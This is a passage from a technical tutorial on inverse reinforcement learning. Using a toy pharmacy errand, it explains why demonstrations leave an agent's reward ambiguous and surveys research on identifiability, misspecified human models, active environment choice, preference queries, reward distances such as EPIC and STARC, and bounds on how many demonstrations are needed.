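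However, someone has to know the limits. If the designer overrates the thief and assumes a shortfall of at most 1 point, the range shrinks to between −3 and −1, which excludes the true value of −4.

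## Why the same demonstrations fit many goals

The methods above seldom identify a unique reward. They return either a range, such as "w is −2 or lower", or one value from that range, determined by the designer's settings. Researchers call the full range the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function consistent with the demonstrations and the assumptions about the demonstrator. When the set has more than one member, the reward is ambiguous, or only partially identifiable.

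The difficulty is older than IRL. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the cost function it minimises. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a very simple example, in which an agent that walks from A to B may like B or dislike A.

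The same demonstrations can fit many goals for three reasons. Some rewards lead to identical behaviour, so no amount of observation can distinguish them. Others lead to different behaviour only in situations the demonstrator never met. Finally, inferring a person's goal from their behaviour requires an assumption about how competently they pursue goals.

### Different rewards, identical behaviour

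If every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, including the recorded purchase. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list this as one cause of ambiguity and rescaling as another. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes no decision. For example, doubling the errand's rewards gives 10 for buying and 14 + 2w for stealing, and buying is still better exactly when w is below −2.

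Neither zero rewards nor doubled rewards are very worrying. Under the noisy-choice model, a demonstrator with a reward of zero would buy only half the time, so the probability of ten purchases in a row would be 1 in 1,024. Doubling the rewards doesn't change the agent's plans, but it has the same effect on the demonstrator's predicted choices as doubling β, so the agent can learn the scale of the rewards only if somebody fixes β.

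Adding a constant to the reward for every step is also harmless if the task goes on forever or always takes the same number of steps. But the errand ends, and stealing takes fewer steps than buying. Adding 1 per step cancels the penalty for each step, so buying earns 10 and stealing earns 10 + w. A demonstrator with w = −1 used to steal, because stealing earned 6 and buying earned 5. The same demonstrator would now buy, because buying earns 10 and stealing earns 9.

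A less obvious change is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced while studying how to give learning agents helpful extra rewards. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, with zero for states where the task ends. Then replace the reward R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

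The agent gains the potential Φ of each state when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. Over a whole route, the gains and losses at the intermediate states cancel, leaving −Φ of the starting state. The total reward of every route from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, so the best route remains the best.

For instance, let Φ be 3 everywhere inside the pharmacy and 0 at home. Walking to the pharmacy then earns −1 + 3 = 2, and going home with the medicine earns −1 + 10 − 3 = 6. Steps inside the pharmacy still earn −1. Buying earns 2 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 6 = 5, as before, and stealing still earns 7 + w. But a reader of the new numbers would think that the demonstrator enjoys visiting pharmacies and cares less about medicine than the old ones suggested.

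Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, potential shaping and positive rescaling are the only reward changes guaranteed not to make the agent choose a worse policy. But the demonstrator acts in one particular environment, where many other changes to her reward can leave her behaviour the same.

### What endless watching would reveal

Suppose the recorder runs for years, until the agent knows the exact probability of every action in every state. Cao and colleagues worked out which rewards would remain, assuming that the demonstrator chooses in the way maximum causal entropy IRL describes. With β for her reliability, a reward fits her behaviour exactly when it has the form

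R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The function v can be anything that assigns a number to each state. Each choice of v gives one reward that fits, and under that reward v(s) is the total the demonstrator expects from state s onwards (including a bonus for acting randomly). The last two terms are potential shaping again, with −v as the potential, averaged over the next states.

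An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 unknown rewards, one for each action in each state. The four action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so only three are independent, and the policy gives only 300 equations. This leaves one number per state undetermined, which is why many different reward functions fit the same policy.

Setting v to zero everywhere turns AIRL's final score into a reward. For a demonstrator with β = 1 who buys with probability 0.881, waiting then earns 2 points more than taking the medicine without paying, and every step with only one option earns zero. Bringing the medicine home therefore earns nothing, yet this reward predicts her behaviour in the pharmacy perfectly. An agent that adopted this reward and could also stay in bed would have no reason to get up and fetch the medicine.

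The demonstrator's choices reflect both immediate reward and future value, as AIRL's score does. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same demonstrator under sufficiently different transition probabilities or discount factors separates the two and determines the reward up to a constant.

A deadline can also help distinguish between goals that fit the same demonstrations. At the last step before the deadline, behaviour depends on the immediate reward (plus any reward for where the task ends), because no later steps remain. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies tasks with a fixed number of steps in which each action has only one possible result. In these tasks, knowing a maximum entropy demonstrator's behaviour exactly is always enough to work out how much better one whole route is than another from the same start. Whether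 it is also enough to work out the reward for each separate step depends on the layout of the environment.

For example, suppose a demonstrator moves around a chessboard, and every move takes her to a square of the opposite colour. If we add 1 to the reward for acting on black squares and subtract 1 on white squares, then without discounting, the total reward for every route of a given length from a given start changes by the same amount. Her behaviour stays the same, so nobody can detect the change by watching her. If she can also stand still, she can spend different amounts of time on black squares over the same number of steps, so the change can affect which route she chooses.

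Kim, Shiragur and colleagues prove a general result for demonstrators that can get from any state-action pair to any other. Given a long enough task, the separate rewards are identifiable exactly when no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. One place to stand still is enough, because standing still is a loop of length 1. They advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values in a maze to give the mouse the option of staying put.

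When chance determines outcomes, demonstrations may not reveal what the demonstrator wants. In another of their examples, every action sends the agent to a completely random state, and one state is worth 10 extra points. A demonstrator who prefers that state cannot reach it more often by acting differently, so she behaves like someone who is indifferent to it.

### Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the use

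*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) addresses the more practical question of whether the remaining ambiguity affects what someone wants to do with the reward. If every reward in the feasible set leads to the same plan, the agent can pick any of them.

Even with infinite data, an optimal demonstrator reveals only which actions are best in each state. If she also takes every best action some of the time, then any action she never takes must be worse. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would make all actions equally good. Her recorded trajectories reveal less than her full policy because they barely constrain the rewards in states she never visits.

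A noisy demonstrator with a known β reveals more about her rewards than an optimal one, because the frequency of her mistakes shows how much worse the alternatives are. An optimal buyer could have any w below −2, but a noisy buyer who steals 11.9% of the time at β = 1 must have a w of −4, provided the agent already knows her other rewards. This advantage depends on her making mistakes in exactly the way the formula assumes.

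Skalse and colleagues prove that, for noisy demonstrators, two kinds of change to the reward function cannot be detected from behaviour. One is potential shaping. The other moves reward between the possible results of a single action while keeping its expected value the same. In Pharmacy World, for example, medical examinations fail a quarter of the time. One demonstrator might get −1 for an examination whatever the result. Another might get 2 for a pass and −10 for a failure, which also averages −1, so the two behave identically. In a town where half the examinations fail, the first still expects −1, but the second expects −4 and may skip the examination.

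How much this ambiguity matters depends on where the agent will use the learned reward. If the agent only has to act optimally in the environment where the demonstrations took place, most of the ambiguity is harmless. But Skalse and colleagues prove that if the results of actions change, the learned reward may imply almost any behaviour wherever they have changed. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the action itself. A designer who rules out such rewards avoids this result, but then has to be right that the demonstrator's reward doesn't depend on outcomes.

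### Trade-offs the demonstrator never faced

Even when two rewards predict different behaviour, the demonstrations may not include a situation in which those predictions differ. The recorded purchase shows that an optimal buyer would give up at least 2 points to avoid a theft, but not whether she would give up 5.

Suppose the agent has narrowed the theft penalty to two candidates, w = −4 and w = −8, and considers them equally likely. With β = 1, the first gives a purchase a probability of 0.881 and the second gives it 0.998. After one recorded purchase, the posterior probability of w = −4 is

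0.881 / (0.881 + 0.998) ≈ 0.47

and that of w = −8 is 0.53. The agent has learned next to nothing about which is right.

The recording fits both candidate values of w almost equally well, and in the original pharmacy the difference doesn't matter because the agent buys under either one. It matters in a shop with a longer queue, where buying takes 9 steps instead of 5 and earns 10 − 9 = 1. Stealing still takes 3 steps, so it earns 3 if w = −4 and −1 if w = −8. The agent therefore steals under the first value and buys under the second.

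More recordings from the original shop help the agent identify the penalty, but slowly. Each purchase multiplies the odds in favour of w = −8 over w = −4 by about 1.13, so the agent needs 24 purchases in a row to become 95% sure. Telling −8 from −12 would take about 1,200, because once the penalty is large enough to prevent nearly all thefts, increasing it hardly changes the recorded behaviour. A single recorded theft is 48 times as likely under −4 as under −8, so it outweighs 31 purchases.

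A more reliable demonstrator makes the two candidates harder to tell apart. At β = 3, both predict a purchase more than 99.7% of the time, so observing one purchase raises the probability of w = −8 only from 50% to 50.06%. At the same β, a single purchase was decisive between w = 0 and w = −4, because those two weights favour different actions in the original shop.

So far the agent has been given the penalty for each step, which is 1. If it has to learn the penalty too, even endless recordings of the original errand aren't enough to identify the demonstrator's goal. If the penalty is c, buying earns 10 − 5c and stealing earns 10 − 3c + w. A demonstrator who buys 88.1% of the time at β = 1 prefers buying by 2 points, which means only that w = −2 − 2c. She may be in a hurry and dislike theft (c = 1, w = −4), or be in no hurry and dislike it half as much (c = 0, w = −2). In the shop with the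 long queue, the hurried demonstrator would earn more by stealing (3 against 1), while the patient one would still earn more by buying (10 against 8).

When many rewards fit the demonstrations, the agent still has to choose a policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing approaches into three groups. The first uses any reward that fits. The second chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit, and the third chooses the policy with the smallest average loss across them. Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging because they consider the first approach too optimistic and the second potentially too cautious.

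The feasible set usually has no outer limit, so guarding against the worst case or averaging evenly requires a cap on the rewards. The demonstrations don't determine this cap, yet it can decide which action the agent chooses. Suppose the original errand has shown that w is −2 or lower, and the designer caps the penalty at 10. In the shop with the long queue, buying loses at most 4 points (if w is really −2) and stealing loses at most 4 (if w is really −10). The average penalty over the range is 6, at which buying and stealing both earn 1, so the two actions tie under both rules. With a cap of 12, buying is better under both rules, and with a cap of 8, stealing is.

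Spreading belief evenly over the rewards isn't neutral either. If w is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 0, then buying is optimal for 80% of the candidate rewards before the agent has seen any demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the usual uniform prior favours some policies in this way, and they construct priors under which every policy starts out equally likely. These priors remove the hidden preference, but the agent's choice in the new shop still rests on a convention, not on evidence about the demonstrator.

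### Not knowing how the demonstrator plans

Everything up to this point takes for granted that the demonstrator pursues her goal, either perfectly or with random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a pair: a reward, and a planner that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy that comes out, and many different pairs produce the same one:

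| Planner | Reward | Buying earns | Stealing earns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest total | −1 per step, +10 for medicine, −4 for theft | 5 | 3 | Buys |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest total | +1 per step, −10 for medicine, +4 for theft | −5 | −3 | Buys |
| Indifferent: buys whatever the reward | Zero for everything | 0 | 0 | Buys |

The anti-rational demonstrator hates medicine, likes theft, and always chooses the action with the lowest reward. Observing her in new environments would not distinguish her from the rational demonstrator. In the shop with the long queue, the rational demonstrator steals because 3 is more than 1, and the anti-rational one steals because −3 is less than −1. Armstrong and Mindermann show that every possible reward fits every possible policy, given a suitable planner, because an indifferent planner can ignore the reward and output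 any policy.

An agent that chose the wrong pair could do a lot of damage. If it took the anti-rational reward from the table and pursued it competently, it would prefer stealing the medicine to buying it, and never bringing it home to either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the agent follows, some reward that fits the demonstrated behaviour makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

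Scientists usually deal with an excess of hypotheses by preferring simple ones, and it seems natural to hope that an anti-rational shopper is a more complicated hypothesis than a rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that she isn't. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and reason as follows:

1. Running a pair's planner on its reward produces the policy. A description of the pair is therefore also a description of the policy, give or take a few lines of code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
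2. The indifferent pair consists of the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward. It is about as simple as a pair can be.
3. Turning a rational pair into an anti-rational one requires two minus signs, so these two are about equally simple.
4. The pair that people would consider correct is longer than the indifferent one, because it must say which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and how large they are.

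The last step is debatable, and they present it as a conjecture. They support it with the anchoring effect, in which irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, change how much they will pay for something. A correct planner would have to include the size of this effect and account for why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and a single person may change their mind when the question is worded differently. This suggests that a correct division into goals and mistakes contains information that the behaviour doesn't supply. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could always invent a language in which the correct pair has the shortest description.

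Simplicity does help once the planner is fixed. Shehab and colleagues assume a maximum entropy demonstrator whose reward may change over time, and look for the reward that changes the fewest times while still explaining her behaviour. They call this an application of Occam's razor, and their algorithm finds an exact answer efficiently. But simplicity couldn't have provided their assumption about the planner.

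### How accurate the model of the demonstrator has to be

Nobody believes that shoppers are anti-rational, and modest assumptions about people can rule out such explanations. If we assume that people get what they want more often than they would by trying to avoid it, we can rule out the anti-rational row of the table. If we also assume that their behaviour responds to what they want, we can rule out the indifferent row. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will be sufficient to infer people's goals. They note that people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so people must already share assumptions of this kind. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't establish them.

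The reply works in the extreme cases. Ordinary people are harder because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, they are rarely either optimal or noisy in the way the formulas require. Suppose the demonstrator minds theft (w = −4) but wrongly believes that her clinic has already paid for the medicine. She takes it without paying on three recorded visits. An agent that considers only w = 0 and w = −4, with β = 1, becomes 99.8% sure that she doesn't mind theft. Further recordings make it surer still, because her mistake is systematic and doesn't cancel out over many errands as random slips would. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies by Owain Evans and colleagues in which assuming noisy rationality failed for this reason.

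Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses mathematically how wrong the model of the demonstrator can be before the inference fails. The results for the noisy-choice model are fairly encouraging. It still yields a reward with the right optimal policy as long as the demonstrator's most likely action in every state is the best one, even if the exact probabilities don't follow the formula. The assumption that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal is much more fragile.

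The guarantee covers only the environment of the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrator in the errand example buys 88.1% of the time, and the agent, assuming β = 1, infers w = −4. If her true β is 2, her true w is −3, and if her true β is 0.25, her true w is −10. Buying is the best action in the original shop for all three values of w, so the error does no harm there. But in the shop with the long queue, an agent with w = −4 steals, and a demonstrator with w = −10 would strongly object to that.

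In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan constructed small biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identified conditions they consider reasonable under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the demonstrator. The errand suggests how a small bias can have a large effect. At β = 1, a demonstrator with w = −8 steals on about 0.25% of errands and one with w = −12 on about 0.005%. A model of her behaviour that is off by about a quarter of a percentage point can therefore change the inferred penalty by 4 points.

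An agent can also learn the planner along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a promising attempt that starts from a noisily rational planner and lets it adapt to a person's systematic errors. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), using a neural network as the planner. Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planning algorithm with a neural network reduced accuracy by more than learning the bias improved it. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, agents would need to combine flexible learning with what researchers already know about human biases.

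## Reducing ambiguity with new environments and questions

Suppose the agent has the right model of how the demonstrator chooses but doesn't know her reward. After seeing one purchase in the original shop, it still can't tell w = −4 from w = −8. Seeing her choose once in the shop with the long queue would help a great deal. Stealing there scores 2 points more than buying if w = −4, and 2 points less if w = −8. At β = 1, she therefore buys with probability 0.119 if w = −4 and 0.881 if w = −8. A purchase there would multiply the odds in favour of w = −8 by 7.4, raising its probability from 53% to 89%, while another purchase in the original shop would raise it only to 56%. A theft in the long-queue shop would be equally strong evidence for w = −4.

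The second shop also separates the demonstrator's hurry from her dislike of theft. Buying 88.1% of the time in the original shop showed only that w = −2 − 2c, where c is her penalty for each step. In the long-queue shop, buying earns 10 − 9c and stealing earns 10 − 3c + w. If she buys there only 11.9% of the time, stealing is worth 2 points more than buying, so w = 2 − 6c. Only c = 1 and w = −4 satisfy both equations.

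### Watching in more than one environment

Amin and Singh developed this idea in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to deal with the ambiguity that remains because the observer has seen too few environments. Earlier researchers had also used data from several environments, but *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that they wanted to imitate behaviour in those environments, not to generalise to new tasks.

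Amin and Singh first imagine an experimenter who can freely change the results of actions and watch an optimal demonstrator. The experimenter lets the demonstrator stay in one state or move to another, and her choice reveals which she prefers. A knockout tournament of such choices finds the best and worst states. For every other state, the experimenter offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjusting the odds until she is nearly indifferent gives the state's value on a scale from 0 to 1. One experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

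Nobody can rearrange a real town that freely. A more practical question is whether two given environments are different enough, and Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a test for this. Watching a noisy demonstrator in one environment leaves one number per state, v(s), undetermined. If she pursues the same reward in two environments, the two expressions for that reward must be equal, so for every state and action

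v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) − v₂(s) + γ₂ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′) = (1/β) [log π₂(a | s) − log π₁(a | s)]

where the subscripts mark the environment. With 100 states and 4 actions, this gives 400 equations for 200 unknowns. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when 199 of the equations are independent, and a computer can check this before anyone records a demonstration. (The constant is harmless here because these tasks never end.)

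Two environments often meet the condition. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random examples with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them met it. In a grid of 100 squares, changing the chance of a random slip from 40% to 20% was enough. Because the test is sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities, they also give a version with a safety margin for estimated probabilities.

Some rewards stay ambiguous no matter how many environments the agent sees. If the demonstrator can't affect part of the state, such as the weather, her behaviour can't show how much she likes it. A shopper who enjoys rain buys medicine the same way as one who hates it. An agent that also can't change the weather doesn't need to know this preference. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward learned in two environments is safe to use in a third exactly when watching the demonstrator in the third would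 reveal nothing more about the reward. In a grid with random wind, observing four demonstrators, each facing a different wind pattern, wasn't enough to identify the true reward, but the recovered reward still produced optimal behaviour under a new pattern.

### Choosing the most informative environment

A designer usually has a fixed list of environments and must spend time or money on each demonstration. For this case, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that picks the environment whose least informative possible demonstration would eliminate the largest part of the feasible reward set. They prove that the rule needs at most a logarithmic factor more demonstrations than the best possible strategy. Checking every possible demonstration takes a lot of computation, so in practice they approximate the rule by sampling.

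*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) uses a measure that is easier to compute: how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour in an environment would respond to a small change in her reward. In the errand at β = 1, this equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability of theft. If the agent's current estimate is w = −6, p is 1.8% in the original shop and 50% in the long-queue shop, so a visit to the second is about 14 times as informative. When many weights are unknown, the method also accounts for earlier demonstrations and picks the environment that would add most to what they have shown.

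The measure depends on the current estimate of the reward, which is unreliable at first, so the method starts with a warm-up in which the demonstrator performs the task in each environment in turn. After the warm-up, the loss in the worst environment on the list falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the list. An environment outside the list may depend on some part of the reward that none of the listed ones reveals, and further demonstrations in the listed environments can't remove the resulting error.

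Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of ten small environments. After 100 demonstrations, they used each learned reward or policy in 1,000 environments that the learner had never seen. The table gives the loss in the worst of these, multiplied by 100:

| Method | Training environments differ evenly | Some nearly alike, others isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
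| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the first column, nearly all the benefit comes from using several environments, and choosing among them adds little. Choosing matters more in the second column, where taking the environments in turn wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. IRL in a single environment did worse than behaviour cloning in both columns, so inferring a reward doesn't help if the inferred reward is wrong.

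In another test, with 100 random mazes, active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. It often picked mazes with no route to any goal. An expert who wanders evenly around such a maze shows that all the squares she can reach are worth the same to her. The warm-up delayed these gains, but the guarantee applies only to the version with a warm-up. The experts were simulated and followed the assumed choice model exactly, with a known β. For experts who deviate from this model, Villin and colleagues prove only that the extra loss is proportional to how far the experts fall short of the best behaviour.

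### More demonstrators, or simpler rewards

If the environment can't change, recordings of other people may help, even if none of them does the task well. In the earlier example with declared limits, a buyer and a thief narrowed w to between −5 and −1. A second thief within 4 points of the best return would show only that w is at least −6, which already follows from the first two demonstrations. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator can never enlarge the set of possible rewards, provided the declared limits are correct. She is certain to shrink it if she spends enough of her time on actions nobody has demonstrated before and her declared shortfall is small enough relative to that time.

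Demonstrators with different skills can make up for each other's gaps. Kim and colleagues built a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals and gave each simulated demonstrator knowledge of only one portal. They measured how far truly optimal behaviour fell short under the learned reward. Going from one demonstrator to 20 reduced the shortfall from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with a maximum entropy method.

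Kim and colleagues' language-model test used arithmetic problems that require chains of calls to five tools. Each of five synthetic demonstrators used one tool correctly and replaced calls to the others with dummy calls. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on these demonstrations and measured how often it scored a correct answer above one with a small error. The rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing. With all five demonstrators in the data, four get any given tool wrong, so a method that rewards frequent behaviour learns the mistakes. The test shows that competence can be learned from a set of incompetent demonstrators, but their errors were unusually tidy, with each demonstrator getting a different tool right.

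Assumptions about the reward itself can also shrink the set of possible rewards. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm's investments in which outside shocks made the full reward impossible to identify. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), two environments determined it exactly. Shehab and colleagues look for the reward that changes the fewest times, but this kind of assumption gives too simple an answer when there is too little data. On a 5-by-5 grid with five changes over 50 steps, their algorithm found about one change on average from 200,000 recorded trajectories, and needed 8 million to recover the times of all the changes.

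### Asking for preferences

The agent can also describe the two routes to the demonstrator and ask which she prefers, so nobody has to find or build another shop for her to visit. The usual model of her answer applies the same noisy-choice formula to the total rewards of the two routes. If the question is about the long-queue shop and she prefers buying, the odds in favour of w = −8 rise by a factor of 7.4, just as they would if she had gone there and bought the medicine.

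Questions can also cover choices that a competent demonstrator never faces. Every recording so far ends with the medicine at home, so none shows what the medicine is worth. The agent can ask whether she would rather steal it or go without. Going without earns 0, while stealing earns 3 if w = −4 and −1 if w = −8, so her answer also gives evidence about the theft penalty.

Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues choose such questions automatically in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). Their algorithm generates pairs of trajectories and searches for the pair where the person's preference should eliminate the most candidate rewards, much as Amin and Singh's rule does for environments. But an answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit of information, and a demonstration can carry far more, so Erdem Bıyık and colleagues combine the two in *Learning Reward Functions from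 Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2022). They form an initial belief about the reward from demonstrations, then refine it with preference questions.

If someone can also say how much better one route is, the answer becomes a constraint of the kind Kim and colleagues use. For example, if she says that buying in the original shop beats stealing by at least 2 points, then w is at most −4. This narrows the range inferred from the buyer and the thief to between −5 and −4. The weakness of all such questions is that people answer them about descriptions, so a person who says she would wait through any queue may not do so when she is standing in it.

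### Acting while several rewards still fit

To act on what it knows, the agent can plan with a single representative reward. Lazzati and Metelli prefer the reward centroid, which is the average of all the rewards in a bounded part of the feasible set. Under their priors, the centroid has a simple formula. For an optimal demonstrator, it gives 1 to the action she took in each state she visited and 0 to every other action there. For a maximum entropy demonstrator, it is log π(a | s), the logarithm of her action probabilities.

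This makes the centroid easy to compute from recordings, but it also means the agent tends to copy what was demonstrated. In the pharmacy, waiting in line earns 1 and taking the medicine without paying earns 0, so the agent would wait forever if the line never moved. Lazzati and Metelli tested the centroid in a grid where the movement commands had been reversed, so that "left" moved the agent right. The agent tended to repeat the demonstrated commands in the demonstrated squares, although they now led somewhere else. The centroid may be the best available average when nothing else is known about the reward, but an agent that follows it is still far from understanding the goal.

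The agent can also choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss. If w could be −4 or −8, buying and stealing in the long-queue shop each lose at most 2 points. The two actions tie even when the agent is 89% sure that w = −8, because this rule ignores probabilities. An agent that weighs the losses by their probabilities would buy. Worst-case planning is also hard to compute in general, and it limits lost reward rather than the risk of theft.

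The agent can also ask before it acts, and the value of asking depends on how much it could lose by guessing. After watching one purchase in the original shop, its best guess in the long-queue shop is to buy, which has a 47% chance of losing 2 points. A reliable answer about w is therefore worth up to 0.94 points. After the agent has watched a purchase in the long-queue shop too, the chance of a mistake falls to 11% and the answer is worth only 0.21 points. If the annoyance of being asked is equivalent to losing half a point, the agent should ask in the first case and act without asking in the second.

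### Checking a recovered reward

A designer can test a recovered reward by planning with it in a new environment and comparing the result with what the demonstrator does there. Shehab and colleagues learned rewards in an open grid, then added walls or squares where the agent tends to get stuck. They scored the policy from each reward by the log-likelihood it gave to correct behaviour. With walls, the policy from their reward scored −1.252, close to the −1.250 from the true reward, while the policies from the two rival methods scored −1.324 and −1.355.

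The result depends on which environments the designer tries. Suppose the true penalty for stealing is −8 and the agent has inferred −4. In a shop where buying takes six steps, buying earns 4, while stealing earns −1 under the true penalty and 3 under the inferred one. Buying is better under both, so the test doesn't reveal the error. If buying takes nine steps, it is still better under the true penalty, but stealing is better under the inferred one.

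Reward distances compare two reward functions directly, without planning. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because potential shaping and rescaling can make equivalent rewards look very different. Adam Gleave and colleagues (2020) dealt with this in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, where they introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first replaces each reward R by

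R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the designer chooses. Any potential shaping in R cancels out of this expression. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones.

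EPIC doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities, so it can count disagreements about transitions that never happen. It can also miss important disagreements about rare events. If only one sampled transition in 10,000 is a theft, even a large error in w may barely change the correlation. Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) in 2023 to correct such problems. STARC distances use the transition probabilities to remove every difference that can't affect behaviour, then rescale the rewards and compare them. Skalse and colleagues prove that these distances give upper and lower bounds on how much an agent could lose by optimising one reward when the other is correct.

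That guarantee applies only to the environment whose transition probabilities were used to calculate the distance. In the original shop, buying and stealing are the only two routes, and w = −4 and w = −8 both rank buying higher, so the STARC distance between them is zero. In the long-queue shop, they rank the routes in opposite orders, so the distance is as large as it can be. Both kinds of distance also require a correct reward for comparison. Researchers have one in a simulation because they wrote it, but nobody has one for a human shopper. A designer could compare rewards inferred from two batches of the shopper's errands, but if the shopper wrongly believed on every visit that her clinic had already paid, the two rewards would agree even though both were wrong.

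## Generalising from one or a few demonstrations

Someone who sees a stranger buy medicine once can guess that the stranger would also pay for bread. The purchase alone doesn't justify that guess, which also relies on what the observer already knows about shoppers. Similarly, an agent that gets between one and ten demonstrations needs prior knowledge of which goals are likely. Without it, the agent can need an enormous number of demonstrations.

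### How many demonstrations a guarantee takes

Abbeel and Ng worked out how many recordings are enough for their feature-matching algorithm. Suppose there are k features, each between 0 and 1 at every step. The designer accepts a return up to ε below the demonstrator's, and a probability δ that the guarantee fails. It is then enough to record

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

trajectories. Rewards are at most 1, so the largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), and ε(1 − γ) is the accepted shortfall as a fraction of it.

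The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average of m measurements strays far from the true average. Abbeel and Ng require every feature's average to be accurate to within ε/(2√k). The k errors then add up to a distance of at most ε/2, which leaves the other half of ε for the imprecision of the algorithm itself. For a shortfall of 10% and a failure probability of 5%, the formula gives:

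| Task | Features | Demonstrations that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| The errand, with discounting | 3 | about 2,900 |
| Driving simulator | 15 | about 19,200 |
| Grid with 64 regions | 64 | about 100,500 |

Halving the accepted shortfall quadruples these numbers. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* proves a bound in which k appears only inside the logarithm, and Syed and Schapire believe their analysis also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The new bound has a larger constant, so it is lower only when there are more than nine features. The bound for the grid falls to about 14,000 demonstrations, but the bound for the errand rises to about 8,600.

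Yet Abbeel and Ng's agent learned each driving style from a single recording, and on the grid it came close to the expert after a few. The bound gives a number of demonstrations that is enough in the worst case, and most tasks are much easier than that. Hoeffding's inequality covers even a demonstrator whose behaviour varies as much as possible. A shopper who always buys, in a town where every action succeeds, produces the same feature counts each time, so one recording gives her averages exactly. The bound also holds for every possible set of weights, although errors in features she doesn't care about do no harm. Finally, it is stated in trajectories, whatever their length, and the two-minute driving recording was a single trajectory that contained 1,200 samples and many encounters with other cars.

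Learning from a few demonstrations can also fail badly. *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning* (2010) studies demonstrations that cover only a small part of a large state space and finds that the quality of the learned policy is highly sensitive to errors in the estimated feature counts.

Syed and Schapire also show that it can help if the designer knows in advance the sign of each feature, meaning whether more of it is good or bad. They treat learning as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make this policy look worst compared with the demonstrator. Suppose a clumsy demonstrator dawdles, sometimes forgets the medicine and sometimes steals it. An agent that matches her features will try to reproduce all three faults. An agent that knows the signs can work out that buying the medicine promptly is better on every feature, so it can outperform her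 without knowing any of the weights.

### The size principle

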